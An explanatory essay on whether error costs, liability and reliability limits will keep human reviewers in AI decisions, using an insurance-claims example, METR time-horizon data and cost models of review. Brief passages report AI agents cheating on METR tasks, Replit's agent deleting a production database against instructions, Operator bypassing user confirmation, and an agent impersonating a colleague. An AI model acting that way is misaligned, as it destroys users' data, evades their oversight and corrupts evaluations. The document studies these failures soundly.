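# Reliability, liability and error costs as reasons to keep humans in AI decisions

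## The argument that error costs will keep humans in charge

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means having people approve, watch or correct what an AI system does. Insurers, banks, hospitals and software firms all practise it in some form, even though people read more slowly than programs and have to be paid. According to the error-cost argument, organisations will keep paying for oversight because AI systems make expensive mistakes, and an organisation that removes people from the process bears the expense. If that is right, self-interest will keep people in control of AI.

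The argument answers the worry that competition could end human control even if nobody wants that. Suppose one firm or state, the defector, stops having people check its AI while its rivals keep checking. The defector moves faster and spends less on wages, so it wins customers (or battles) from its rivals, which must then drop their own checks or go under.

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), by the essayist Gwern Branwen, is one of the best-known statements of the worry. A tool AI gives advice and leaves the acting to a person, while an agent AI acts by itself. Gwern argued that agents have the advantage because they don't wait for a person at each step, and because they learn better when they can choose their own actions, including which data to gather and which computations to run. Researchers at RAND, the American policy research organisation, have since modelled the economics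 of a "Tool World", in which AI only makes people more productive, and an "Agent World", in which AI does tasks by itself at least as well as people and can copy itself.

In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, a series of blog posts from 2016, the AI-risk researcher Kaj Sotala argued that a company that kept its managers would probably lose to one that put an AI in charge. The AI could think faster than the managers, take in more information at once and avoid the office politics of any large organisation. Sotala expected this competitive pressure to start while AI systems were still narrow and to intensify as they became more general. A malfunctioning AI could badly damage the company relying on it, so big established companies would hesitate, but their hesitation would give start-ups a chance to beat them.

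Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extended the argument from companies to whole societies. They expect that AI will eventually make better and faster decisions about investment, supply chains and resource allocation, putting companies with strict human oversight at a serious and perhaps fatal disadvantage. They argue that the law adds to this pressure, because employing people brings minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions, while running an AI system brings few comparable burdens. Expectations add to it too, because once firms and workers think AI will take over a task, they stop investing in the human skill for it, which makes the takeover more likely.

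All of these authors assume that AI acting alone will, on balance, be good at the job. Those who make the error-cost reply dispute that assumption. They agree that firms follow their incentives, but argue that once mistakes are counted, those incentives favor keeping humans in charge.

### A founder's objection

The co-founder of a start-up that had raised more than $75 million made this argument in reply to Sotala's version of the worry, in an online discussion in 2016. The co-founder drew on experience of how investors and senior managers treat risk.

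The founder granted that companies rush to automate some jobs, and gave two explanations. In some cases the company has already reduced the job to a script. A restaurant can let a machine flip burgers because, if the machine fails, the restaurant can go back to paying a person $10 an hour. In other cases someone else pays for the mistakes. Uber could want self-driving cars, the founder argued, because the car's owner would pay for a crash. Neither explanation applies to corporate strategy, where a failed product loses hundreds of millions of dollars and the company learns of the failure only after the money is gone.

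The founder's next argument was legal. Directors owe shareholders duties of care and loyalty, so when a strategy AI makes a disastrous choice, the shareholders sue the directors personally. The directors' indemnity insurer refuses to pay because senior management deliberately took itself out of the loop, which looks irresponsible in hindsight. The founder thought that people who foresaw this would never let an unproven AI set strategy, and that AI would spread through companies as an adviser.

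Sotala moved somewhat toward the founder's view but raised several objections. Trading firms already trusted software with enormous sums, even though a software fault had cost Knight Capital $440 million in 2012. Human strategists also make ruinous mistakes, so the size of a possible loss counts against the AI only if the AI is more likely to cause it. The founder did expect AI to have the higher error rate for a good while. Privately held companies, Sotala added, may have no outside shareholders to satisfy. Another participant defended the founder on trading, saying that separate risk systems limit what trading software can do and that people watch the trades. The reply was that if those limits are themselves software, they hardly bring people back into the process.

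Sotala's best point, though, was that trust can grow in steps. A company could treat its AI like a junior employee, supervising it closely at first and giving it wider responsibilities as its record improved. Insurers and shareholders would probably be less and less likely to call that irresponsible, because people looking back tend to judge a company against what careful companies were doing at the time. If a hundred careful companies have each widened their AI's authority a little every year, the next one to do so doesn't look reckless, and its directors' fear of personal liability fades without any change in the law. The founder admitted that the evidence was anecdotal, but the prediction about insurers can be checked against the policies they now sell.

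### One insurance claim

Words like "adviser" and "in charge" cover several different arrangements. To separate them, suppose a driver sends an insurer photographs of a dented car and a garage's $4,000 estimate, and an AI system assesses the claim.

With a human *in the loop*, the system proposes a payment, which a claims handler must approve before the insurer pays. With a human *on the loop*, the system pays or refuses claims by itself while a handler monitors its decisions and can freeze or reverse them. Under *full automation*, the system pays or refuses claims and nobody approves or monitors them individually, though the insurer may still audit a sample every quarter. *Augmentation* means using AI to make people more capable while they keep making the decisions. Here, the handler decides the claim and uses AI to summarise the file or spot a doctored photograph.

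Oversight is *effective* when the handler has the time, information, skill and authority to change the outcome. The handler's presence alone does not ensure this. A handler who must clear a claim every twenty seconds is formally responsible but will seldom change anything, so the oversight is *nominal*.

If the system gets the claim wrong, the *error cost* is the whole loss that follows, whoever bears it. If the system pays out on a fraudulent claim, the insurer loses $4,000. If it refuses an honest claim, the driver loses the $4,000, and perhaps a job that needed a car, while the insurer keeps the money unless the driver complains, sues or warns other customers. The driver's loss is an *externalised cost*, the part of an error cost that falls on people other than the actor who caused it. So the insurer can have a strong reason to check the system's payments and almost no reason to check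 its refusals.

Whether human review saves money also depends on the reviewer's *catch rate*, the share of AI errors that the reviewer finds and corrects. The *break-even error rate* is the AI error rate below which human review costs more than it saves. The insurer also needs to know something about the pattern of the errors, as well as their number. *Reliability* means how consistently, robustly and predictably a system performs, as distinct from its average success. If the errors cluster in claims that the insurer can recognise in advance, it can send those claims to a handler and let the rest through. Otherwise, it has to check every claim or risk letting errors through.

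### What Narayanan and Kapoor predict

The best-known current version of the reply is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect controlling AI to become a growing share of human work, with market forces driving most of the change: "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." They add that regulation can and should strengthen this tendency.

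Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect people to go on approving everything AI does. They define human-in-the-loop control as review and approval of every AI decision or action, and they think it usually sacrifices so much of the benefit of automation that either the reviewer becomes a rubber stamp or a less safe competitor wins. Kulveit and colleagues take a similar view of this arrangement.

They expect a looser collection of controls to last, including audits before and during use, monitoring that brings in a person when a system behaves unexpectedly, circuit breakers that halt operations past a safety threshold, strict limits on what a system can access, and designs that keep actions reversible. Some of these put a person on the loop. Others, such as periodic audits and circuit breakers, are compatible with full automation of every claim in the insurer's queue. The prediction could therefore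 come true even if no claims handler ever opened a file, and a survey showing that insurers had stopped approving claims one by one would not refute it.

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay also acknowledges that markets can fail. Races to cut safety were common in the American garment, meatpacking, steamboat and mining industries. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute them to companies' ability to push the costs of poor safety onto others when customers and workers could not easily judge the danger. They hold that such races end once regulation makes companies bear those costs. They think the self-driving car industry shows that safety and commercial success can go together. In social media, however, market forces did little to restrain companies, and researchers still dispute which harms the recommendation algorithms caused. The refused insurance claim could follow either pattern, because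 one driver can point to one wrong letter, but a slight bias across a million refusals would be much harder to attribute to anyone.

*What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) is the newest version of the reply. It is the text of a conference keynote by Narayanan, published in July in AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter the pair now run and named after the essay. Narayanan argues that, for now, an AI agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, doing high-stakes work and running without people. Many companies that hurried to automate with agents are finding limits, costs and even legal liabilities, for instance when an agent deletes production data. Narayanan does not leave the longer run to the market, however, and argues that preventing a future in which AI systems own and run companies will take policy and politics, and will be hard. That seems to put less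 weight on business sense than the 2025 essay did.

### The five premises

None of these authors sets the argument out step by step. Reconstructed, it needs five premises:

1. AI systems acting alone make costly errors that are hard to predict.
2. The actor who removes the humans bears the cost of those errors.
3. Human oversight saves more than it costs.
4. This stays true as AI improves.
5. The costs arrive soon enough, and surely enough, to stop a defector.

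If all five hold, a firm that cares only about profit will keep its people, and a rival that drops them will suffer for it before other firms copy it.

The claim about costly errors (premise 1) is the easiest to support. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, observe that a user who gives an agent a goal also gives it room to decide how to pursue that goal, and that a small mistake can cascade because agents act fast and across many systems at once. But the speed that makes an agent's mistakes costly also makes it hard for a person to intervene in time, so evidence for premise 1 can also be evidence against premise 3.

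Who bears the cost (premise 2) depends heavily on law. Under *negligence*, a company pays for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. Under *strict liability*, it pays whether or not it took care. Either rule deters a company less if it is *judgment-proof*, meaning unable to pay the damages it owes, as a small start-up with a risky product may well be. This matters here because Sotala expected start-ups to be the defectors. States are a different case, since ministries have no insurers or customers to discipline them. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that most of the accidents resulting from a country's lax rules happen within that country, and they compare AI with nuclear power, which, unlike nuclear weapons, never set off an arms race. But they exclude military AI from their analysis, so the comparison doesn't cover the setting where the worry about states is strongest.

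Premise 3, that oversight saves more than it costs, holds only if adding a reviewer to an AI reduces losses by more than the reviewer's wages plus the cost of the delay. People on both sides tend to forget half of this comparison. Showing that AI makes terrible mistakes isn't enough to establish the premise, because people make them too.

Forecasters disagree about how long this argument will hold as AI improves (premise 4). *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025, brought Narayanan and Kapoor together with the team behind AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and superintelligence soon follows. Both groups thought it possible that AI would still be unfit for high-assurance settings in 2029. They also agreed that AI would stop being a normal technology if "strong AGI" arrived, defined as systems that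 learn, adapt and operate autonomously at least as well as top humans. Such systems would by definition match those humans in reliability, so both groups accept that the premise could stop holding. The AI 2027 team expected the reliability problems to disappear probably within ten years and plausibly within five, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected this to happen much later. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), writing with three colleagues in *AI as Normal Technology*, criticized Google's announcement that a team of agents had built an operating system for about $900. They nevertheless accepted that it added to mounting evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

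The normal-technology view has some internal tension on this point. In a guide to the thesis in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that many limits on the power of AI systems are, and should be, external to the systems, so that better engineering cannot remove them. A court's power to award damages is external in this sense, but an error rate is a property of the system that engineers can reduce. The sentence about business sense therefore relies on the part of their view most vulnerable to technical progress.

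Timing (premise 5) matters because a cost that arrives late may not deter anyone. If a defector can take most of a market in two years and the first serious judgment comes in five, its rivals will have copied it long before they learn how much they could owe. Narayanan and Kapoor raise a related problem, that a company might be so large and powerful that its eventual bankruptcy is small consolation for the damage it did.

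### Is liability a kind of force?

People who say that markets will keep humans in charge often cite laws as evidence, which muddles the claim. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) gives typical examples: the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems; its General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts decisions that machines take alone; and corporate AI policies, which promise that a person will review outputs before customers see them. The two European laws *require* oversight, and an insurer under such a rule must keep its claims handler even if the handler never saves it money. Firms *choose* the oversight in their own policies, presumably because they expect fewer losses or happier customers. *Priced* oversight falls between the two. The law leaves the firm free to automate but makes it pay for the consequences, through liability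 or the resulting insurance premiums.

There is a good case for counting liability as a way of forcing firms to keep people in AI decisions, because courts and legislatures create it. Without it, victims bear many of the costs of errors. Narayanan and Kapoor list liability, along with standards, inspections and labelling, among the regulatory tools that make companies bear the costs of poor safety. People who think AI needs no new rules because lawsuits will discipline careless firms are therefore still relying on rules.

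The objection is that liability makes firms pay for errors but doesn't dictate how they respond. An insurer facing lawsuits over wrongful refusals can keep its human handlers, buy a better model, refuse fewer claims, or automate everything and set money aside for settlements, and it will pick whichever is cheapest. This seems closer to how firms behave. A legal requirement for human oversight stays in force until legislators repeal it, however good the AI becomes. The financial reason for oversight weakens as the AI's error rate falls, and once handlers cost more than the errors they prevent, the insurer dismisses them without breaking any law. Until then, liability at least gives the insurer a reason to catch errors, which a bare requirement to employ a handler does not.

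The error-cost argument has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, a firm's own losses and its customers' reactions would be enough to make it keep its people, even without liability or oversight rules. The weak form adds liability, and it is much more plausible for the insurer's wrongful refusals, where the firm's own losses are close to nothing. But the weak form also depends on the law, which can change. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from replacing people to spend some of their growing economic power on shaping policy and public opinion, and an insurer that makes money from unchecked refusals would have an obvious interest in keeping its liability for them low.

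## How often AI agents fail, and how far the failures can be predicted

Suppose the insurer with the queue of car claims can choose between two AI agents that each get 95% of claims right, which means about 50 mistakes in 1,000 claims. The patterned agent fails only on hail damage, which makes up 5% of the queue. The random agent can fail on any claim. The insurer can send the patterned agent's 50 hail claims to a handler and accept its decisions on the other 950. To find the same number of mistakes by the random agent, somebody has to read all 1,000 claims, twenty times as many.

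So the insurer can't tell from an average success rate whether it can do without its handlers. Premise 1 of the error-cost argument is that AI systems acting alone make costly errors that are hard to predict, and their unpredictability matters most.

### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

The most direct test of this comes from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. Narayanan is also an author, so the paper comes partly from people who already held the normal-technology view. They looked at how engineers in aviation, nuclear power and the car industry think about reliability, and took four dimensions from them:

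- *Consistency*: whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions.
- *Robustness*: whether it still works when a tool breaks, a data format changes or someone words the request differently.
- *Predictability*: whether its stated confidence indicates when it will fail.
- *Safety*: how bad the consequences are when it does fail.

Twelve metrics cover these dimensions. For outcome consistency, the researchers run each task several times, take the share *p* of runs that succeed, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does an agent that always fails, because either way the user knows what to expect. An agent that succeeds in four of five runs scores only 0.36. The insurer's patterned agent would score 1, while the random agent, which has a 95% chance of handling each claim correctly, would score about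 0.81.

Two of the predictability metrics are easy to confuse. Calibration measures whether an agent that reports 80% confidence succeeds 80% of the time. Discrimination is the share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the agent was more confident about the success. The random agent could report 95% confidence on every claim and be perfectly calibrated, but its reports would be useless for deciding which claims to read. An insurer that wants to send only doubtful claims to a handler needs an agent with good discrimination.

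The safety score is one minus the product of the probability of breaking a rule and the average severity of the violations. An agent that breaks a rule in 2% of tasks, always with the worst severity, would still score 0.98. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide rare disasters.

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models worked as agents on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, where agents change bookings and issue refunds. The team used 26 of the 50 tasks in its airline section, because earlier researchers had found errors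 in the other 24. The agents did each task five times. The team also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random.

Over those 24 months the models became much more accurate, but their overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. They handled broken tools well, but many had trouble when someone rephrased the request. Calibration improved noticeably. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse than older ones.

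The insurer's claims handling looks more like τ-bench than GAIA because it is structured and has written rules, and the agents were improving on τ-bench. Serious violations there were rare, and the newest models broke fewer rules. But the most common violation in every model was getting a charge or refund wrong, which is the mistake an insurer would worry about.

The evidence is limited because 26 customer-service tasks is a small sample, an AI model judged the safety violations, and each benchmark used only one scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step). Consistency also can't lag behind accuracy indefinitely, since high enough accuracy makes outcomes consistent. An agent with a 99% chance of success on every task scores 0.96 on outcome consistency. High accuracy doesn't guarantee good discrimination, however, because an agent that fails on only one claim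 in 1,000 could still give no sign of which one.

### How long a task an agent can handle

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get harder. It rates difficulty by the time a human expert needs, runs the agent on a large set of mostly software tasks, and fits a curve to the results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time, and the 80% horizon as the length at which it will succeed four times in five. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human expert two hours, which the agent usually finishes several times faster.

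An AI agent's time horizon is much shorter when the required success rate is higher. GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, according to METR figures relayed by the LessWrong user tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the horizon at any success rate *p* as *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β), where *h* is the 50% horizon and β describes how steeply success falls with task length. Extrapolating from GPT-5's two figures with this formula gives a 95% horizon of just under four minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

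METR also looked at what a 50% success rate consists of. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest. So some of its failures were consistent and others were random. An insurer could catch some of the random failures by running the agent several times on each claim and sending the claim to a human handler when the answers differ. This would catch fewer of the consistent failures, because the agent might give the same wrong answer every time.

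The horizons have since grown so quickly that METR has trouble measuring them. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the best 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March METR already put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which reached at least 16 hours according to The Decoder. METR also warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

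METR's estimate of the 50% horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model it tested in June, depended on how it scored cheating, meaning attempts to pass a task by illegitimate means. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR (2026) considered none of these a robust measurement. The cheating is also evidence for premise 1, since an automatic check could pass work that a client would reject.

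In November, METR published a new version with longer and more open-ended tasks, described in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In January, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days, or a little over four months, for the period since 2023, and about seven months for the period since 2019.

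Outside analysts have mostly confirmed the trend but doubt the individual numbers. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, although the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

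### How errors build up over a long task

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple model to explain why agents succeed less often on longer tasks. In the model, an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, so its success rate falls exponentially with the task's length. An agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks would succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks, because it would have to get through two hours in a row without a fatal mistake. It would succeed on about 6% of four-hour tasks.

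Gus Hamilton reanalysed the METR data with a model in which the failure rate can fall as the task goes on. The chance of success is 0.5 raised to the power (*t*/*T*)^κ, where *t* is the length of the task and *T* is the 50% horizon. If κ is 1, this is Ord's model. If κ is below 1, the longer an agent has worked without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute. Hamilton estimated κ at between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and at about 0.37 for people. The two models fit the data about equally well, and Ord has since said that Hamilton is probably right.

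For an agent with a one-hour horizon, taking κ as 0.7, they give these chances of success:

| Task length | Constant failure rate (Ord) | Declining failure rate (Hamilton) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 84% | 77% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 32% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 16% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 5% |

Hamilton's model predicts a higher success rate than Ord's on long tasks but a lower one on short tasks. The short tasks matter more to a firm that must avoid mistakes, because it will keep its agents' tasks short. GPT-5's figures fit Hamilton's model better. Under a constant failure rate, its 50% horizon of 137 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but the reported 80% horizon is 25 minutes, which corresponds to a κ of about 0.67. This is weak evidence, since both horizons come from a curve that METR fitted, but it suggests that agents fail at short tasks more often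 than Ord's model predicts.

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced how this happens in 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. They had an AI model read each run in full to find where the error began. The median error began 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A problem was flagged in 31% of runs, but no response removed the error.

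Their running example, from a separate published run, is an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

The 18% figure probably exaggerates how early things go wrong, because the protocol was to find the earliest fault that led to the failure. The study covered only failed runs, so it can't show how often runs fail. It does show that the error is often visible to anyone who reads the whole record. This makes failures easier to detect than to predict, but it doesn't help a handler who sees only the final answer.

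### One mistake, repeated thousands of times

The calculations so far have assumed that failures are independent. If the insurer adds a second AI agent to check its claims agent, and each independently misses 5% of problems, both will miss only one problem in 400. But *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites recent experiments in which agents sharing the same model tended strongly to fail together, so multiplying their error rates underestimates how often both fail. In the worst case, the checker misses every problem that the claims agent misses, and the insurer pays for a second agent but still misses one problem in 20.

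The same thing happens across a queue of claims. Copies of one model might all misread a clause in the same way, while a hundred human handlers would make plenty of mistakes but not all the same one. If the clause matters in 2% of a million claims, the insurer could wrongly refuse 20,000 drivers before anyone noticed, even though its agent was right 98% of the time.

But correlated errors are also easier to find. An audit of 200 randomly chosen claims would include about four of the wrong refusals, and an auditor who recognised the pattern could fix all of them at once. The insurer would then have something close to the patterned agent, although only after the first batch of drivers had their claims wrongly refused. So correlated errors are a strong reason to keep auditors and a much weaker reason to have a person approve every claim.

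### The newest models on real work

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out after Rabanser and colleagues' tests. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, had tried both of them and four other models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of employees, not even the two models that top its index of benchmark scores, so an employer can't conclude from a high place on the index that a model can do the job.

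METR's November update supports this. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model intensively on coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, but this is harder for work that depends on judgment.

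AI agents may perform far worse in office work than in tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google had released on their internal use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact multiples deserve little trust, because Naam estimated the METR horizons from Epoch's index, and critics have questioned whether it is suitable for this. But METR itself says that its tasks are cleaner than most real work, and that scores drop substantially when people grade the results as a whole instead of relying on an automatic check.

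The remaining weaknesses may also be harder to anticipate. The management scholar Ethan Mollick used Fable 5.2 before its launch and judged it close to expert level on much computer work, but still well behind people in some areas. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he added that the gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or invented facts. If so, the insurer may find it harder to write the rule that sends the right claims to a handler, even as the number of bad decisions falls.

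Two incidents from 2025 show what such failures can look like outside a test. An AI assistant made by Replit, a coding platform, deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that could shop online, made an unauthorised purchase, bypassing the step where the user was supposed to confirm it. Rabanser and colleagues point out that these agents had seemed capable in internal assessments. The Operator case is more awkward for people who rely on a human in the loop, because the agent bypassed the human check.

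Stories like these can't establish an error rate, though. As Pan and colleagues argue, a count of incidents means little without the number of tasks the agents carried out, which hardly anyone publishes.

### How fast premise 1 is weakening

METR's trend shows very rapid improvement and the Princeton reliability results show very little, but they mostly measure different things. METR's horizons track how often agents fail on a task of a given length. Rabanser and colleagues mainly examined how consistent the agents are and whether their failures can be predicted. Together, the results suggest that errors are becoming rarer much faster than they are becoming predictable.

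METR's figures allow a rough estimate of how quickly agents become more reliable. METR has found very similar trends at 50% and 80% success, and expects the same at higher levels. If GPT-5's curve is typical and horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, agents will go from 50% to 80% success on a given kind of task in about nine months, from 50% to 95% in about 19 months, and from 50% to 99% in nearly two and a half years. These estimates are based on one model's curve and on clean software tasks. Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than such extrapolations predict, so the lags are probably longer for messy work.

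Premise 1 therefore holds today for open-ended work that depends on judgment, where even the newest models fall short and their failures are hard to foresee. It is much less secure for short, structured tasks with clear rules, such as settling a claim for a dented car. The insurer's agent may soon make so few mistakes on these claims that their unpredictability hardly matters. Random errors in 5% of claims are a good reason to have a person read every file, but random errors in one claim out of 5,000 probably aren't, unless a single error would be ruinous.

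## When a human reviewer is worth the cost

The more an error costs and the less it costs to read files, the rarer errors must become before the insurer can stop reading them. Premise 3, that human oversight saves more than it costs, depends on how these two costs compare.

Let *p* be the AI's error rate, *L* the loss from each error and *d* the reviewer's catch rate. Reviewing one decision prevents an expected loss of *d* × *p* × *L*. Against this stand *c*, the cost of the review including any delay, and *h*, the expected harm per decision from reviewers who overturn correct answers. Review pays when

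*d* × *p* × *L* > *c* + *h*

so the break-even error rate is (*c* + *h*) / (*d* × *L*).

As an invented example, suppose a handler spends six minutes on each claim and costs the insurer $50 an hour, so *c* is $5. An error costs $2,000 on average, handlers catch 60% of errors, and they never overturn a correct decision. The break-even error rate is then about 0.42%, or one claim in 240. If the agent gets 5% of claims wrong, each $5 review prevents $60 of expected losses. If it gets one claim in 5,000 wrong, each review prevents 24 cents. If an error costs only $200, the break-even rate rises to about 4.2%, and review is barely worth its cost even when the agent gets 5% of claims wrong.

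Handlers sometimes overturn correct decisions. If they do this to one correct decision in 500, again at a cost of $2,000 each time, *h* is about $4 and the break-even rate rises to 0.75%. An agent with a 0.5% error rate, which was worth reviewing before, no longer is. This harm matters more as agents improve, because reviewers have fewer errors to catch but just as many chances to overturn a correct decision.

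The 60% catch rate may be too high for a handler with six minutes. *L* also covers only the insurer's own losses, so a wrongful refusal adds little to it unless the driver can make the insurer pay.

### Reviewing only the doubtful decisions

The insurer can have people review only the claims that the agent flags as doubtful. Suppose the agent flags 10% of claims, and these contain 80% of its errors. The flagged claims then have eight times the average error rate, so reviewing them is worth the cost whenever the agent's overall error rate is above about 0.05%.

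At an overall error rate of 1%, 1,000 claims contain ten errors. Reading all of them costs $5,000 and prevents six errors and $12,000 in losses, a net gain of $7,000. Reading only the 100 flagged claims costs $500 and prevents about 4.8 errors and $9,600 in losses, a net gain of $9,100. Reading the other 900 claims would cost $4,500 and prevent only $2,400 in losses. It would save money only if the overall error rate were above about 1.9%.

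So the same reasoning supports keeping human reviewers, though in far smaller numbers. Flagging makes some human review worthwhile at much lower error rates, but the insurer now needs only a tenth of the handlers, and 90% of its decisions take effect without anyone looking at them.

C. K. Chow published the general rule in 1970, in work on pattern recognition. A machine that can decline to answer, at a fixed cost, should do so when the probability that its best answer is wrong exceeds the cost of declining divided by the cost of an error. For the insurer, this means applying the break-even rate to each claim instead of to the average. With the first set of numbers, a claim with a 1% chance of error goes to a handler, but one with a 0.1% chance doesn't.

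The rule is only as good as the insurer's figures for each claim's chance of error and the cost of an error. That cost is hard to set when an agent acts for a person whose wishes nobody has fully written down. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, argue that it is generally infeasible to specify a person's preferred choices completely, and list when an agent should defer to a human as an open question for economists.

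### Bigger decisions

An improving agent may still need reviewers if firms keep giving it bigger decisions, because the break-even rate falls as the stakes rise. Suppose the insurer moves its agent from dented cars to injury claims, where an error costs $20,000. If a review still costs $5, the break-even rate drops to about 0.04%. The agent's error rate would have to fall to a tenth of its previous level just to leave the case for review unchanged.

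But an injury claim takes longer to review than a photograph of a bumper. If the review also costs ten times as much, the break-even rate is back at 0.42%, and reviewing a more accurate agent is again not worth the cost. Larger stakes strengthen the case for human review only to the extent that they grow faster than the cost of checking. They are most likely to do so when a decision is large but simple, such as releasing a single big payment, and least likely when it is large because it is complicated.

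The stakes would also have to grow fast. At the pace estimated earlier from METR's figures, an agent's error rate on a given kind of task falls from 5% to 1% in about eleven months. To offset that, the loss per error would have to rise fivefold relative to the cost of review in the same period. An insurer might manage this once by moving from dent claims to injury claims, but it can't do so every year because it will run out of bigger claims.

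### How much review real agents need

The flagged-claims example assumed an agent that is very good at spotting its own mistakes. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how good current agents are at this and how that affects the amount of human work. Most of the team works at Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers.

Researchers gave 16 AI systems 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system had to find the evidence, apply the clinical standard, and give a verdict and its confidence in that verdict. The researchers accepted verdicts above a confidence threshold and assigned the rest to a hypothetical clinician, assumed to be right 90% of the time. They chose each system's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. A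 system qualified if the test showed, with 95% statistical confidence, that the system and the clinician together met a reliability target.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed a clinician for 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 for only 29.6%. Sonnet 5's confidence better distinguished its correct answers from its mistakes. Its discrimination score was 0.68, compared with 0.60 for GPT-5.4 and 0.5 for guessing.

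The size of that gap depends partly on the chosen target. Some systems use only a few confidence levels, so their thresholds can move only in large steps. Qwen-3.7-Plus was as accurate as MiniMax-M3 and had better discrimination, but it needed review in 61.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax, because its nearest usable threshold overshot the target. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence levels and could meet the target only by sending every case to the clinician.

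None of the 16 systems flagged its errors nearly as well as the agent in the insurance example. An agent with 80% of its errors in the 10% of cases it flags would have a discrimination score of about 0.85, and the best system scored 0.71. With Sonnet 5, the less confident half of the cases contained about 70% of the errors. If the same were true of the insurer's agent, reviewing the less confident half would pay above an error rate of 0.3%, not much below the 0.42% for reviewing everything. Reviewers' jobs are safer when agents are bad at flagging their own errors, so the slow and uneven progress in discrimination that Rabanser and colleagues found is, for now, good for human oversight.

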